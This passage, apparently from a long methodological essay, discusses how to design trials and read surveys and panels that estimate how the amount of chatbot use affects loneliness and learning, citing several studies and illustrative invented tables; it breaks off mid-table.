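Pay can create the opposite imbalance, as it may have done in the Stanford experiment. One remedy is to pay everyone the same amount for answering surveys and pay separately for keeping to the assigned minutes. People who stop using the chatbot then still have a reason to answer the final survey, and the analysts can keep them in their assigned group.

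### Capping heavy users

Assigning light users to an hour a day raises an ethical problem, because the trial would test whether that much use harms them. There is already some reason for concern, because loneliness rose in the large French trial, which required much less use.

A safer trial would recruit people who already chat for an hour or more a day and randomly assign them to carry on as usual or to cut down to 20 minutes, 5 minutes or none. Nobody would be asked to use the chatbot more. *Causal effects of social media use* took a similar approach with people who spent at least two hours a day on social media. The researchers chose heavy users because earlier studies had found larger changes in them, and asked them to cut down rather than stop because cutting down fits more easily into daily life.

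Recruiting heavy users also avoids diluting the measured effect of a cap. A 20-minute limit changes nothing for someone who chats for ten minutes. If only one user in five would otherwise exceed the limit, the average effect across all users will be a fifth of the average effect on that group.

This trial estimates a curve for heavy users only, so it doesn't show what would happen if light users chatted for longer. But before a company sets a limit, it most needs to know how the amount of use affects heavy users, and the trial measures that. If the company with the voice feature ran the trial with and without voice, it would learn whether voice harms heavy users at any amount of use or only when they talk for an hour.

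Capping use carries risks, since heavy AI users in the relationship-seeking trial were more distressed than lighter users at separation from the chatbot. Researchers should therefore reduce use in stages, exclude people in crisis, and offer support from a person. Even then, any bad effect may come partly from being cut off against one's will rather than from using the chatbot less.

Participants may also get round the limit by switching to other apps. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) randomly assigned half of a group of students to a limit of ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat combined. Those students switched to instant messaging, their total time on devices did not fall, and their well-being did not change significantly. A cap on ChatGPT alone could similarly send people to Claude or Gemini, and the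 trial would then measure the effect of switching chatbots instead of using them less. So the cap should cover every chatbot a person uses, as the browser extension in the Stanford experiment tried to do.

### The trap in nudging people

An encouragement design is the cheapest option. Researchers randomise a nudge, such as a daily reminder to open the app or a suggestion to take a break, and people remain free to ignore it. They then estimate the effect of use as

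(average outcome with the nudge − average outcome without it) / (average use with the nudge − average use without it).

Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, worked out what this ratio means when the dose has more than two levels. Their example was schooling in the United States, where pupils born early in the year reached the legal leaving age after slightly less school. Among men born in the 1920s, those born in the first quarter had 0.18 fewer years of schooling than those born in the last quarter and earned about 0.9% less per week. Dividing the difference in pay by the difference in schooling gives a return of about 5.3% per year of school.

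Not every year of school contributes equally to that figure. Angrist and Imbens proved that the ratio is a weighted average of the effects of the separate steps along the curve. For doses numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the weight on the step from j − 1 to j is

wⱼ = share of people whom the nudge carries across step j / sum of these shares over all steps.

A step that the nudge carries nobody across has a weight of zero. A person who moves up two steps counts at both.

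This weighting can mislead when the effect of extra use depends on how much people already use the chatbot. Suppose people use a chatbot for 0, 20 or 60 minutes a day. Going from 0 to 20 minutes raises well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, and going from 20 to 60 lowers it by 0.2. Three companies with identical products and users each try a different nudge.

| Nudge | People it moves from 0 to 20 | People it moves from 20 to 60 | Change in average well-being | Estimated effect per step |
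|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Invitation to inactive users | 15% | 5% | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| Prompt to continue a conversation | 5% | 15% | −0.02 | −0.10 |

The company that sends the general reminder estimates an effect of zero, although the reminder helped or harmed everyone whose use it changed. The other two companies reach opposite conclusions about the same curve. A larger sample would make each company more confident in its conclusion but would not bring the conclusions closer together.

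Economists have met a similar problem in research on family size. An earlier study fitted a straight line and concluded that having more siblings does not affect how children fare. Mogstad and Wiswall (2016), in *Testing the quantity-quality model of fertility*, let the curve take any shape and found nonzero effects.

A single on-off nudge cannot show how the effect changes with the amount of use. Several nudges can help if they change use over different ranges. For example, one might invite people who never use the chatbot to try it for 20 minutes, and another might suggest that people stop after 20 minutes. If the invitation moves nobody beyond 20 minutes and the suggestion moves nobody below it, researchers can use the first to estimate the effect of use up to 20 minutes and the second to estimate the effect of use beyond that. They should be able to check roughly whether these conditions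 held in the usage logs.

The weighted average also depends on the nudge not pushing people in opposite directions. Angrist and Imbens give an example in which finishing school benefits everyone, but the comparison still comes out at zero. The nudge leads two thirds of the people it affects to finish school and a third to drop out, and those who drop out lose twice as much as the others gain. Reminders could cause the same problem if they brought some people back to a chatbot and annoyed others into muting it.

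The other assumption is that the nudge affects the outcome only by changing use. A message that suggests taking a break and phoning a friend would violate this assumption, because the phone call might relieve loneliness even if the person used the chatbot for just as long. A plain time limit is less likely to have a separate effect like this.

Researchers can also nudge use by giving randomly chosen people access to a feature. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) did this in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where some customer service agents got access to a generative AI tool and could decide how much to use it. The estimate applies only to agents whose use rose because they got access. Similarly, an estimate from nudging people to use a chatbot less probably won't apply to the most committed users, who may ignore every suggestion to stop.

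### Assigned minutes and chosen minutes

Even a perfect four-group trial might not show how an hour of chatting affects people who choose it. Most people in the 60-minute group would never have chatted that long on their own, and a conversation someone has for pay may differ from one they seek out.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how choice affects people's experience of a single conversation. Participants recalled an emotional event and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text conversation. The final analysis covered 944 people.

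Among participants who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction (by 1.22 points) and wish to continue than those who got a human. Among participants who had chosen a human, the AI scored significantly higher only on satisfaction, by 0.52 points. A language model rated the AI's replies as no more empathetic towards people who had chosen it, so the difference seems to lie in how people received the replies.

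However, people who got a human partner rated the conversation about equally whether or not they had wanted one. If getting their choice had raised people's ratings, it should have done so with human partners too. The results fit better with the idea that people who choose an AI are those who respond well to it.

If the same holds for minutes, an hour a day could be pleasant for people who would choose it and tedious for everyone else. A trial that assigned an hour to a cross-section of users would then overstate the harm to real heavy users. It could instead understate the harm if the people most drawn to long conversations have the most human contact to lose. Five-minute ratings of a conversation can't show which is true, because they don't measure loneliness or what a person gives up over a month.

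Researchers can copy the most useful part of the design by asking all participants, before randomisation, how many minutes a day they would like to chat. They can then compare the assigned amounts separately among people who wanted a little and people who wanted a lot. Because everyone answers before being assigned, each of these comparisons is still randomised. The same question would help in a trial of caps, where people who want to cut down may react differently from people who don't. The Stanford experiment admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed some of the people most attached to AI.

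Assigned chatbot use can also change what people choose later. After the five-minute conversation, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The shift occurred regardless of which partner people had originally wanted. In the ChatGPT voice trial, Shi and colleagues found that participants' preferences moved towards AI and away from humans when their daily conversations were personal. A trial that assigns an hour a day could leave some participants using chatbots more than before, so researchers should keep measuring use and loneliness for several months after the assigned period ends.

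## Testing whether a benefit survives repeated use and removal

Whether a chatbot seems to help or harm can depend on when researchers measure the outcome. In the relationship-seeking trial, the warm chatbots' advantage in appeal shrank over a month, and in the Stanford experiment, loneliness was still lower two weeks after the break from AI ended. The clearest reversals come from studies of learning and problem solving. In several, people solved more problems than a control group while they had a chatbot, but fewer after they lost access to it.

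This kind of reversal can occur without any change in the amount of use. The same ten minutes of help can count as a benefit when measured in the tenth minute, while the help is still available, and as a harm when measured in the eleventh, after it has been removed.

### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, for a flat fee. About half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and because wrong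 answers carried no penalty, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

In the second trial, everyone first tried three easy problems without AI. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked examples that disappeared when the chatbot did. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test, with five before the removal and three after.

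The table shows the results on the final three problems. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control | Solved among problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) | 79% / 83% |
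| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

In both fraction trials, the AI group had solved more problems than the control group while it had the chatbot.

After the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the chatbot mainly to get answers. These people then solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Existing differences between the people could explain this gap, rather than any effect of answers or hints. People in the AI group who reported not using the chatbot at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although both had worked unaided, so their lead probably reflects such differences. The groups had scored about equally on the three easy problems, but these were probably too few to reveal the difference.

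### What the criticism gets right

Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz (writing as Health Nerd, 2026) argues in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You “Lazy And Dumb”?* that the trials don't support such alarming conclusions.

The first trial's comparison is invalid because its exclusion rule affected the two groups differently. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI group had the chatbot for those 12. Including a few people who failed an attention check, they dropped 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group. The rule therefore removed people who couldn't do fractions from the control group but kept them in the AI group. Suppose such people made up about 24% of the remaining AI group and solved none of the final problems, while the rest solved 74%. The group's solve rate would then be 0.76 × 74%, or about 56%, which is close to the actual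 57%, even if AI had no effect on anyone.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the second trial, they based exclusions on the easy problems that both groups had tried without AI, which removed 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The AI group still did worse, including among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%).

Skipping explains only part of the remaining effect, although Meyerowitz-Katz attributes almost all of it to skipping, since a skipped problem counts as unsolved. Among the problems people attempted, about 7 of the 13 points remain in the reading trial and about 4 of the 6 in the second fraction trial. These comparisons are no longer randomised, because people choose what to skip, but if they skip the problems they would have got wrong, the comparisons understate the gap. Giving up is also one of the two outcomes the researchers set out to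 measure. Skipping is a bigger problem for interpreting the result, because somebody who skips a problem may still know how to solve it.

Another suggested explanation is that control participants secretly used ChatGPT in another window, while people who had just lost the official chatbot didn't bother to open it themselves. Nobody supervised the participants, so some may have done this. But if most of the control group had cheated in the fraction trials, they would have solved about as many problems as the AI group from the start, but they solved fewer. Cheating is harder to rule out in the reading trial, where the two groups did about equally well until the chatbot was removed.

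The remaining objection is that losing a tool is discouraging. If researchers took away people's calculators near the end of a test, their effort would probably dip too, and nobody would conclude that calculators harm the brain. Removing the control group's sidebar doesn't rule out this explanation, because losing three worked examples that people have already seen is a much smaller loss than losing a tool that answers everything. Because the unaided problems followed immediately, the trials can't separate the effect of missed practice from a temporary reluctance to work by hand. Testing people again the next day and paying them for correct answers would help to separate the two.

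The most trustworthy estimate, from the second fraction trial, is a drop of 0.20 standard deviations in unaided performance (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). This is credible evidence of a small, immediate harm. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the harm lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

### Practice scores and exam scores

The same pattern has appeared in classrooms. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with no AI. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only resources such as the textbook and notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

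| Version | Practice score with AI, compared with control | Exam score without AI, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted GPT-4 | +48% | −17% |
| Tutor version of GPT-4 | +127% | About the same |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions a success.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. The exam penalty could be larger today, because students might copy more from a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, or smaller, because a newer chatbot might explain things better. The comparison between the two versions is less affected by the model's age, because both ran on the same model and the difference on the exam came from the safeguards.

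Test conditions matter in programming courses too. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 results from 10 studies with 1,069 students. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| Was AI allowed in the assessment? | Studies | Advantage of students who learned with AI (g) | 95% confidence interval |
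|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| No | 7 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The average over all the studies was 0.14, which describes neither kind of assessment. The two rows come from different studies with different students, and only four of the ten studies were experiments, so something other than the test conditions may have contributed to the gap. In the lower row, the benefit disappeared, but there is no clear sign that it reversed into a harm.

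Whether to test people with or without the assistant depends on the situation they will face. A programmer who will always have an assistant may care most about the score with it. The score without it matters in a closed-book exam, during an outage, or when somebody has to judge whether the AI's work is right.

However, a high score with AI help doesn't mean a person will score well without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a negative correlation between the two scores (−0.31, among 97 people). People who had practised with AI also rated their success in the unaided round more highly than people who had practised alone, though they didn't reliably perform better. Asking users how much they have learned therefore can't replace testing them without AI.

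### A gain that was still there a week later

Taking the chatbot away doesn't always turn a benefit into a harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly split 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States into two groups. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open on the screen. The other could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but not AI. All students then took a test without aids. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without aids. The researchers had not told them to expect either.

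| Work done without AI | Advantage of the group allowed AI, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | +0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later | +0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later | +0.24 | 0.083 |

The delayed results are less certain than the immediate result, but they agree with each other, and the essay graders didn't know which students had been allowed to use AI. More students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test, which might explain about a fifth of the group's lead, but nobody broke the rules a week later.

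This experiment avoids the main weaknesses of the online trials by Liu and colleagues. Staff supervised the students in person, correct answers earned lottery tickets for cash prizes, and the delayed test came long after any annoyance at losing ChatGPT would have passed. The result isn't an outlier either. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested students without AI after they had studied with it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.29). Many of those tools were designed for teaching, so the average may overstate the benefit of ordinary chatbots. Even so, students can fall below the control group when AI is removed, but they usually don't.

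The way students used the chatbot may explain some of the disagreement. Among those who used ChatGPT at Middlebury, 61% had it explain and assist, while 9% had it do the work for them. The second group's essays were rated 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's while they had AI and 0.14 below a week later, but this group was only about six people, who chose their own way of working. Better evidence comes from six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes report that those learners scored higher on later tests in four of the six. The task may also matter, since people get better at fractions by doing them but can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation.

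#### Why fixed study time matters

Both groups in the Middlebury experiment studied for about 33 minutes, probably because the laboratory offered little else to do. The experiment therefore measured how much students learn from a given amount of study time. Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall, because students working at home may use it to finish sooner.

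The figures in the paper show how much this could matter. Without AI, the session raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations. With AI, it raised them by 1.02 + 0.28 = 1.30. If learning is proportional to time, students with AI lose their advantage once they cut their study time by more than

1 − 1.02 / 1.30 = 22%.

A cut of that size is realistic. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and found that they completed homework 30% faster after they adopted AI. With 30% less time, the gain in the Middlebury session would be 0.7 × 1.30 = 0.91 times the gain without AI, so a chatbot that helps students in a supervised session would harm them at home.

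The Chinese exam results fit this account. After adopting AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and, within six months, 20% lower on monthly closed-book exams. Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as other students scored the same. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so other differences between early and late adopters could explain part of the loss.

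### Whether more help does more harm

Most of these studies compare some AI use with none. They show that whether AI helps or harms can depend on when people take the test, but not that a little help is beneficial and a lot is harmful.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to randomising the amount of help. In the experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order. During the middle phase, some of them could click a button to reveal the position of one object by giving up a randomly assigned number of points. Everyone solved puzzles without help before and after this phase.

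| Condition | Average requests for help | Improvement from first to last phase, correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No help available | 0 | 1.95 |
| Help at a high price | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Help at a low price | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The improvement shrank as help got cheaper, which is weak evidence that more help meant less learning. The difference in improvement between cheap help and no help was significant only on a lenient one-sided test (p < 0.10), as was the difference in requests between the two prices. Of the 82 people who could buy help, 33 never did. In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate and differed only in speed. All three groups improved, with no sign that a little help was better than none. The help came from a simulated aid that gave no explanations, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that can teach.

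Studies with repeated sessions are rarer still. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed news items with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy before discussing an item with the AI was 6.8 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited attended all three sessions. The study also had no group that judged the same news without AI, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, so harder items in the last session could have produced the same fall.

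The evidence that harm builds up over time is stronger but not randomised. In the study by Strömberg and colleagues, scores on high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss emerged only after about two years. There is also some evidence that a loss can outlast the training that caused it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less, and that the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

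None of these studies randomised the number of assisted sessions, so nobody yet knows whether, or at what amount of use, a benefit to learning becomes a harm.

### A measurement schedule

A trial that could answer this question would combine several tests with at least two amounts of use.

| Step | When | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline test without AI | Before assignment | Starting skill, and the only fair basis for excluding people |
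| Test with the chatbot | Last session | The benefit while people have it |
| Test without the chatbot | Next day | The immediate effect of having relied on it |
| Delayed test without the chatbot | Four weeks later | What people have retained |
| The same tests in groups with more sessions | After 12 sessions instead of 3 | Whether the effect changes with the amount of use |

Each test needs new questions, because otherwise people may remember the answers. The choice of control group also matters, because a chatbot can leave people more skilled than if they had not practised but less skilled than if they had practised alone. Trattner recommends two control groups, one that practises the same skill without AI and one that does something unrelated.

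Extra sessions bring extra practice, so a group with 12 assisted sessions needs a control group with 12 unassisted ones. If groups with 3 and 12 sessions both meet once a week, they also differ in length of exposure. Spreading each group's sessions over the same 12 weeks avoids this. All groups should finish in the same week so that everyone waits equally long for the delayed test.

Researchers also have to decide whether to fix the length of a session. Fixed sessions measure how much people learn per hour. Letting people leave when they have finished is closer to what happens at home, and the result then includes any learning they lose by finishing early.

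The same schedule would work for loneliness, but a questionnaire given the day after the chatbot is removed may partly measure distress at losing it. A questionnaire given a month later is a better guide to the chatbot's lasting effect.

### How the test date changes the conclusion

Suppose a company follows this schedule with a chatbot that helps people study statistics. The table shows invented average scores out of 100. The control groups practise alone and never have the chatbot.

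| Test | 3 sessions: alone | 3 sessions: chatbot | Effect | 12 sessions: alone | 12 sessions: chatbot | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Last session, with the chatbot | 58 | 75 | +17 | 70 | 85 | +15 |
| Next day, without it | 58 | 54 | −4 | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Four weeks later, without it | 54 | 57 | +3 | 66 | 58 | −8 |

Results from the last session alone would show a large benefit from both 3 and 12 sessions, and results from the next day's test alone would show harm from both. The reversal with amount of use appears only after four weeks, when the chatbot has helped people who had 3 sessions and harmed people who had 12.

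The scores after 3 sessions could follow this path if people were reluctant to work by hand the day after they lost the chatbot, but the reluctance faded and they still remembered the chatbot's explanations. After 12 sessions, the missed practice would outweigh what they had learned from the explanations.

Four weeks later, students who had used the chatbot for 12 sessions still scored 8 points above their own baseline, so the sessions had not eroded their skills. But they had gained only half as much as students who practised alone, and only one point more than students who had used the chatbot 3 times.

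## Reading dose-response claims from surveys and panels

Trials that assign people to several amounts of AI use are expensive and rare. Most claims about light and heavy use therefore come from surveys, which question people once, or panels, which question the same people repeatedly. Participants in both decide for themselves how much to use AI, so a curve drawn from their answers may reveal little about its effects on them.

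### A peak at three tools

In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey, 1,488 US workers rated their own productivity. The average rating rose with the number of AI tools they used up to a point, then fell as the number increased further.

| AI tools used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average self-rated productivity | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Workers with four or more tools rated themselves lower than workers with three, but still higher than workers with one. The figures therefore don't show that having four or more tools is worse than having one. At most, they suggest that a fourth tool makes things worse for people who already have three.

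Even that claim needs more evidence than four averages. The number of tools is a poor measure of the amount of use, because someone who works in one chatbot all day counts as 1, while someone who opens four for five minutes each is in the top group. The ratings are also self-reported, and using several tools may feel tiring without reducing what a person gets done.

People may also add tools because their work is going badly, perhaps trying a fourth because the first three haven't helped. This is reverse causation, where the supposed outcome influences the supposed cause. Differences between jobs could produce the same shape. If programmers typically use three tools and feel productive, while managers who test products for their teams use five and feel less productive, the averages will peak at three even if the tools have no effect.

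The drop of 0.4 points could be due to chance if few people used four or more tools. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be 0.28 points with 100 people in each group, but 0.44 points with 40 in each, which is larger than the drop.

### A line that flattens

The survey of 1,131 Character.AI users is a better study, but readers can easily take its main result for a reversal. In the preprint of *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, well-being was higher among intensive users in general but lower among companionship users, with a wider gap at high intensity. The regression behind this is

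well-being = b₀ + 0.30 × I − 0.40 × C − 0.31 × I × C + other terms,

where I is intensity in standard deviations above the average, and C is 1 for people who named companionship as their main purpose and 0 for everyone else. The coefficients appear to be points on the seven-point well-being scale. The standard deviation of well-being was about 1.3 points, so 0.30 points is about 0.23 standard deviations.

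The table shows what the equation predicts, relative to a person of average intensity who uses the chatbots mainly for something else.

| Intensity | Other users | Companionship users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.30 | −0.39 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.30 | −0.41 | −0.71 |

The gap widens because well-being rises with intensity among other users. Among companionship users, well-being hardly changes with intensity (the slope is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so intensive users were no worse off than light ones. This slope is imprecise because only about 133 people named companionship as their main purpose. The printed confidence intervals imply a range of about −0.25 to +0.23, which is compatible with either moderate harm or moderate benefit.

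The flattening also depends on how the researchers identified companionship use. When they used people's own descriptions of their chatbots, such as "friend" or "partner", 51% of participants counted as companionship users instead of 12%. The interaction between companionship use and intensity was then 0.01 (p = 0.934), so well-being rose with intensity about as steeply for companionship users as for other participants. In the donated chat histories, the interaction was −0.13 and not significant (p = 0.144).

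The slope for self-disclosure, meaning how willing people were to tell a chatbot personal things, does change sign. Among people who named companionship as their main purpose, each standard deviation of self-disclosure went with a change in well-being of 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 points, compared with +0.08 points among other users. But this too was clear only with the forced-choice question, and reverse causation is an especially plausible explanation, because people in distress have more to disclose whatever effect the chatbot has on them. Among the messages that revealed the most, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

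Press summaries can add errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the preprint's regression, each standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being 0.36 points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.14 points higher among people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Intensive users with few close contacts had lower well-being than intensive users with many, but higher well-being than light users with few.

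It is unclear why intensive users were happier. One of the seven intensity questions asks whether people are proud to tell others that they use the chatbots, and people who are content with their lives may be more likely to say yes. Five of the seven, like the well-being questions, ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, so a general tendency to agree could raise both scores. The two reverse-worded well-being questions only partly offset this.

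Results for companionship differ in other populations. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey from Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. One of its analyses coded non-users as 0 and three bands of usage frequency as 1, 2 and 3. A straight line through those codes has only one slope, so it could not show a reversal even if the data contained one.

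### What a second survey adds

Surveying the same people again should help to establish whether heavier use or lower well-being came first. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Among people who started with similar well-being and intensity of use, those who used the chatbots more intensively at the end had lower well-being, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of intensity (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14).

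The sign is the opposite of the one in the single survey. This doesn't show that intensive use helps at first and harms after a year, because about half of the single survey's participants had already been using Character.AI for more than a year. The two analyses also measure different things, as an example with two hypothetical users shows.

| | Minutes a day, first survey | Well-being, first survey | Minutes a day, second survey | Well-being, second survey |
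|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 4.0 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Ben | 60 | 5.0 | 80 | 4.8 |

In each survey, the heavier user is happier, yet both people became less happy as their use rose. Ben may have had a better life to begin with, in which case comparing him with Anna shows nothing about chatbots. The two Character.AI results could differ in sign for the same reason, even if the effect didn't change over time.

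The follow-up still doesn't settle the direction of causation, because the researchers measured final use, time spent with other people and final well-being in the same questionnaire. Someone who became depressed in the sixth month might have turned to chatbots and stopped seeing friends as a result. A safer comparison uses only the intensity measured at the start. Based on the paper's coefficients, its association with later well-being is −0.03 + 0.42 × (−0.08), or about −0.06 standard deviations. This association is small, and some of it could come from people whose well-being was already declining at the start.

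Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating people's use between the two surveys as a blend of their first and last answers. The association stayed negative in every version but weakened as the first answer got more weight. This pattern fits a recent effect of use on well-being and reverse causation equally well, and the blended answers add no information about what happened between the surveys.

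The evidence for displacement is also weaker than the abstract implies. The abstract attributes the links between engagement and well-being mainly to less in-person contact, but contact accounts for only between a quarter and a third of the association between intensity and well-being. The path through contact is −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02, and −0.06 remains after allowing for it. The shares for companionship use and self-disclosure are similar. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show that it is zero. A single question measured contact in bands of hours per day, and a more accurate measure might account for more of the association.

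### Comparing people with themselves

Anna and Ben illustrate the idea behind within-person models, which compare each person's heavier periods of use with their own lighter ones. The simplest version is

yᵢₜ − ȳᵢ = β × (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ) + error,

where xᵢₜ is person i's use in survey t, yᵢₜ is their well-being, and x̄ᵢ and ȳᵢ are their own averages over all the surveys. Anna's average use is 20 minutes and her average well-being is 3.9. In the first survey she was 10 minutes below her average use and 0.1 points above her average well-being, and in the second she was the reverse. Ben's deviations are identical, so β is −0.01 points per minute. Everything that stays constant about a person, such as upbringing or a generally cheerful temperament, cancels out.

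The panel by Folk and Dunn is better suited to studying change than the Character.AI follow-up, because it had four surveys, four months apart. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that increased use was followed by more isolation at the next survey. If both links are causal, isolation and chatbot use increase each other, but a single survey would show only that lonely people use chatbots more.

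On the broader scale of social connection, loneliness predicted chatbot use, but use did not clearly predict loneliness. A study using only this scale would therefore have found reverse causation and no clear harm. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that feelings of isolation change more easily than a person's whole self-image. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Also, a significant result on one scale and a non-significant result on the other don't prove that the two effects differ.

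The same article states that increasing chatbot use "even in small amounts" made a difference to loneliness. The study did not test whether there is a safe range of light use, so this statement is not evidence against one. A straight-line model implies that small amounts have an effect whether or not they do. Only 26% to 30% of the participants used chatbots socially at any one time, which leaves few people for a separate analysis of the heaviest users.

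Within-person comparisons don't remove causes that change over time. A breakup might make someone lonelier and also lead them to use a chatbot more. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events. People felt less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results. Smaller events they didn't ask about, such as a friend becoming busy, could still affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

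The simple equation also assumes that loneliness in one survey has no influence on use in the next. Folk and Dunn found that it does, so a model of their data should estimate effects in both directions. A common choice is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which separates each person's usual levels of use and loneliness from temporary changes. It then tests whether an unusually high level of one predicts an unusual level of the other in the next survey. The result depends on the time between surveys. If chatbots affect loneliness within days and the effect fades within weeks, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it.

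Estimating a dose-response curve is also difficult because only people whose use changes contribute to β. Someone who chats for two hours a day throughout the study adds nothing to it, even though heavy users are the main concern. Anna's move from 10 to 30 minutes doesn't show what would happen to her at 120.

Researchers can also add a comparison group. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched people who used AI companions with similar non-users, compared how the two groups' social media posts changed, and found mixed results. This design removes trends that both groups share, but it estimates the effect of using a companion at all, not the effect of using it more.

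### When loneliness is both a cause and a result of use

Researchers usually deal with a confounder, a factor that influences both use and outcome, by comparing people who are alike on it. This method fails for loneliness because loneliness and chatbot use can influence each other. Loneliness in February influences how much someone uses a chatbot in March and how lonely they are in April, so the analysis has to adjust for it. But loneliness in February may also result from chatbot use in January, in which case comparing only people who were equally lonely in February removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

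An invented panel of 320 people illustrates the problem. In the first month, half use a chatbot heavily and half use it lightly, effectively at random. Heavy use makes people lonelier, so 120 of the 160 heavy users are lonely at the end of the month, compared with 40 of the 160 light users. In the second month, three quarters of the lonely people use the chatbot heavily, and three quarters of the others use it lightly. Use in the second month has no effect on loneliness. At the end of that month, everyone who was lonely after the first month scores 3 on loneliness, and everyone else scores 2.

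The true effect of two months of heavy use is +0.50. If everyone used the chatbot heavily, three quarters would become lonely and the average score would be 2.75. If everyone used it lightly, the average would be 2.25. The researchers, however, see only the people who happened to stay heavy or light users.

| Use in both months | Lonely after the first month? | People | Weight | Weighted number | Final loneliness |
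|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 90 | 1.33 | 120 | 3 |
| Heavy | No | 10 | 4 | 40 | 2 |
| Light | Yes | 10 | 4 | 40 | 3 |
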